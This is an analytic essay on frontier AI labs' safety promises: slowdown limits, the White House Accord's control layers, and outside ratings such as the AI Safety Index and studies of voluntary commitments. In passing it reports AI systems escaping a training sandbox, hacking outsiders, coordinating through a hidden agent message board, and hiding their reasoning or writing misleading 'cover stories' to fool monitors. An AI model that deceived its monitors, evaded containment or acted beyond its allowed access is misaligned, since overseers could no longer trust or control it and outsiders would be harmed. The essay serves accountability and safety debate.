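Whether a slowdown helps the leading labs depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one lab's best model scores 100 and a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. A speed limit of 10 points a year keeps the leader 20 points ahead for as long as it lasts. A ceiling of 110 stops the leader after six months, and the rival draws level a year later. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress are closer to a speed limit, while OpenAI's thresholds work like a ceiling that rises when a lab proves its safeguards work. Even a ceiling, which seems fairer to challengers, could favor a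 large lab with many safety researchers, because that lab might be the first to get permission to exceed it.

### A promise that depends on everyone else

Cynics can more easily criticize the condition that all rivals must slow down too. A company that makes this promise gets credit for caution immediately but gives up nothing until its rivals agree, which may never happen. Zuckerberg has already refused a coordinated slowdown.

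Both companies can answer that they made some sacrifices without waiting for other labs. OpenAI says that, besides its pauses in the summer, it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* sets out the company's argument that shared rules would let each lab hold back with a clearer idea of what its rivals must do. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI means some of what it says. They also weaken the claim that a lab can't slow down alone without falling behind, because OpenAI still released one of the strongest models on the market in November.

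A conditional promise can be credible if its terms are precise. A group of American states has agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined to decide the election. Each member state has already passed the law, so they won't need to negotiate again when that happens. Subject to antitrust law, labs could sign a similar commitment that named the rivals who had to join, the limit and the inspectors. OpenAI's proposal is still far from this because it leaves the limit and the inspectors open. A lab that signed first would lose nothing if the others refused, so refusing to sign would suggest that it didn't want to slow down even if its rivals did.

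### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred to leave safety to the companies. David Sacks, who had dismissed talk of a slowdown, remained one of the president's advisers on AI. Trump resisted calls for new safety rules and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he invited the industry's leaders to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI).

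Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They agreed to four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls and monitoring work, and that staff fix the problems they find |
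| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company fixes the problems |

If a model broke into a website during a test, the controls should detect it. If they didn't, the internal team should find out why, and if that team missed the problem too, the auditor should notice. This addresses OpenAI's failure in July, when staff saw warning signs and didn't pass them on. The Accord also covers training, so a company can't meet its terms by checking only the products it sells. But it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a model, and it doesn't limit the pace of development.

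Trump called the agreement "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei signed the agreement but told reporters it was only "a start". OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products the same day. During Altman's speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

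The Accord creates no legal duties. The signatories accepted that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Even without that, the Accord may have some indirect effect, because a company that publicly promises an audit and skips it could face a claim that it deceived its customers. California makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's safety statements. The Accord is also the only one of these initiatives that Meta, Google and xAI have all signed as companies, so a future administration that wanted to limit the pace of AI development could naturally add the limit there.

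### What was in place by December

By early December the labs had made the most progress on inspection. Evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had named four outside organisations as its first embedded assessors. The companies still had until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors they had promised after the Accord. They had not agreed on a common threshold or a limit on speed, and Amodei's five principles were still an outline for a law.

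For a report published on 24 November, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than anything on sale. In tests, researchers had found these models difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control. Some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

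That last finding is a problem for OpenAI's plan, which makes monitoring the first test. A model that can fool its monitors by writing false reasoning could pass that test. One researcher told Mills that models that are actually smarter than people will succeed in tricking them, and that many current safety methods will then stop working.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But the companies did not reject the account in their published replies. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us". Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and some thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

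Some employees thought the technical problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the labs and sell only the models' output, such as scientific results or work for businesses. This would keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but it would not slow the race, because the labs could still use the models to build stronger ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

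## What outside ratings find about company practice

Calvin and Amodei each judged Anthropic by examples he chose. Organisations that rate AI companies apply the same criteria to every company, so they have less room to pick examples that suit an argument. But they rely mostly on what companies publish, and a company can publish an excellent policy without following it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest-ranging of these ratings. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it published the open letter, signed by Musk, that asked labs to pause. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, rewards people who find flaws in it, and protects whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up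 to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. The experts include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, the group Calvin works for. They used fixed descriptions of each grade. A C for safety frameworks, for example, means that a company outlines the risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or details of who decides. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3.

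| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
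| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies in December 2025. Since then OpenAI has slipped from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F, while Meta has risen from D to D+. Some of these changes may be tiny, since OpenAI's 2.28 just misses the 2.3 needed for a C+ and xAI's 0.65 just misses a D−. The changes in rank are larger. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework and did more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the experts criticised it for Grok's images of undressed women and children.

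The experts also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", citing a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept the promise for which it had given up the Pentagon's business, but its model may still have played a part in a disaster. A rating based only on whether companies keep their promises would not capture such a case.

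### The lowest grades

The companies did worst on existential safety. Here the experts consider whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, monitors the models it uses internally, publishes relevant research and supports outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The best grade in December was a D, The Independent reported.

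The Future of Life Institute found no public plan at any of the nine companies that put a number on the risk of losing control. It also found no explicit strategy at the top three for keeping AGI under control. Those three did better than the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The grades are low partly because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing plan. An A requires an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards, and a lab could spend its whole budget on safety research without discovering one. The experts also disagree with the labs about method. One objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". A lab could reply that detecting deception is a necessary step towards preventing it. But if the science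 needed for a good plan is missing, a lab has a strong reason to slow down until it has one, so the low grades are still a fair criticism of companies that keep racing.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 items, each quoted from the original text. A company got a point for an item if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had complied, and none otherwise.

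OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The worst results were on protecting model weights from theft. Companies averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These single items also did badly:

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence |
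|---|---|
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | None |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Share information about risks with government | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Google, Inflection |

A company that scored zero on an item may still have kept its commitment. The companies had promised to publish reports on only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to reveal how they protect their model weights from theft. Still, for each of the three items on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without helping anyone steal a model.

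The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research in a study that ran to the end of 2024, the year it broke up its Superalignment team. Because the item was scored yes or no, a company could cut its safety research and still get the point, as long as it did some. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. The commitment to label AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because companies that made neither got full marks.

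The promises were hard to score because they were worded vaguely. Two of the researchers independently scored every item and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 results, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. If careful readers can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the company can easily claim that it did.

### The Seoul promise and the safety frameworks

The companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By late 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20, and eight had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026.

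In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Nuclear power is a harsh comparison for a young industry. But the researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

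The biggest gap was in governance, meaning who makes the decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best governance practices would score 75 percent, while the median score was 20 percent. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audits. Most companies also avoided firm commitments to important actions, writing, for example, that they "may consider" a pause.

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to consider a pause could hardly violate that promise, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Each fine is also small, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

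*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists eight companies whose frameworks include conditions for halting development, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the list does not distinguish firm conditions from weak ones, and the Future of Life Institute found that all four of these companies had weakened theirs. Anthropic's change was the most widely noticed. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would put on hold" further work if its safeguards fell behind, and in the second that its response "may involve" a hold. The third version contains no such commitment. Meta replaced the instruction "Stop" at its highest risk level with "Develop with Mitigations".

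All four companies signed the Seoul promise to governments in 2024, and they now promise less in their own frameworks. Companies can have good reasons to revise a framework, and Anthropic gave several, but the Seoul promise makes no exception for careless rivals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

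### How much labs spend on safety

A company's budget should be better evidence of its priorities than its policies are. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethics. To check a lab against this standard, an outsider would need to know its total research budget and the part it spends on safety. The figures in the index are much more limited:

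| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba Cloud 4, the other four none | Publications from 2023 to May 2026 on preventing extreme risks | Unpublished work, the cost of each paper, and all other research |
| Z.ai: "10+" | Technical staff in its safety team, which works on the safety of current products | The company's total staff |
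| OpenAI: $7.5 million | A commitment to a British-run fund for outside alignment research | OpenAI's own research |
| Google DeepMind: $5 million to $15 million a year | Grants to outside safety researchers | Google's own research |

These figures don't show what share of each company's research is on safety. Google DeepMind's 40 papers could be a large part of a small programme or a small part of a large one. The institute asked companies how many people worked on technical safety, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. Head counts would reveal few secrets, so there seems to be no good reason to leave them out.

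Gan's assumed baseline gives a rough idea of what a third would mean. In it, a lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety, so safety gets about 9 percent of the research total. Raising safety's share to a third of the same total would take about 18 percent of the lab's computing power, more than three times as much. In his model, racing labs remained more likely than not to cause a catastrophe even with a larger safety budget of 25 percent.

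A lab could also meet the standard by changing what it counts as safety work. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 study whether models deceive people and 250 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Its safety staff is 10 percent of the total if only the first group counts, and 35 percent if both do. People could likewise disagree about which work counted toward OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power. A published percentage would therefore be useful only with a list of the projects it included.

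### How weighting changes a grade

The institute counts all six domains equally in the index's overall grades, so a company's openness matters as much as its plan for keeping advanced AI under control. A different weighting could change Anthropic's overall grade, because the company got its best grade for sharing information and its worst for existential safety.

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. They add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55. The published score is 2.66, apparently because the letters round the exact domain scores down. Other weightings of the same letters give these results:

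| Weighting | Anthropic's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| All six domains equal | 2.55 | C+ |
| Existential safety counts for half, the other five share the rest | 2.05 | C |
| Existential safety left out | 2.80 | B− |
| Information sharing left out | 2.40 | C+ |

Anthropic would get a C from someone who considers extinction the main danger and a B− from someone who dismisses that risk. The ranking depends less on such views than the grades do. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, so OpenAI would rank higher only if nearly all the weight went to risk assessment, where both get a C+ but OpenAI's exact score is higher.

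The graders' own views affect the results too. David Krueger, one of the seven, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that rejects this view will lose marks. Mistral, whose leaders play down extreme risks, came last. Its rank isn't just a penalty for its opinions, because it also failed on current harms, where the experts looked at its weak results on ordinary safety tests. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the seven experts disagreed.

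### What the graders could not see

The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Companies in China have less reason to publish voluntary promises because the state already imposes rules on them. The institute explained those rules to its experts to make the comparison fairer.

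OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much outsiders can miss. The experts ranked the company first in this domain, praising its broad tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI had also described a system that monitored all its standard internal coding agents. But the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without such monitoring. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the experts could not have known about the board because OpenAI had not disclosed it.

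OpenAI said in the survey that outsiders finished testing its model only after many of its own staff were already using it. It also said that it had no written rule requiring it to tell any outside body when a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. An expert could have marked OpenAI down for both without seeing inside the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier.

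The grades also predate most of what the labs did to slow down or give evaluators access in the second half of 2026, so they may now be too low for OpenAI and Anthropic in some respects and too high in others. Two other sources fill some of the gaps. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often models cheat, regardless of what their developers have published, and METR's reviewers saw enough of Anthropic's internal data to question the company's account of how fast AI was speeding up its research.
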